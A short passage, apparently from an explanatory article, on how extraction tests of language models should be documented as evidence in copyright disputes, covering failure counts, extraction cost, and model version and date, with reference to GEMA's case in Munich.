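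The record should also include failed attempts, because a judge can't work out the success rate from the successes alone. For example, if a newspaper obtains 100 copied articles in 30,000 attempts, the rate is one in 300. That rate applies only to the kind of prompt the newspaper used.

The cost of extracting a text helps a court judge whether anyone would use a model instead of the original. Three quarters of a novel extracted for $2.44 could compete with a bookshop copy, but Cooper argues that scattered fragments costing hundreds of dollars could not.

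Finally, the tester needs to record the exact model version and the date, because the other side may not be able to repeat the test. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, five months before the hearing in Munich. GEMA's evidence for that model consisted of screenshots.
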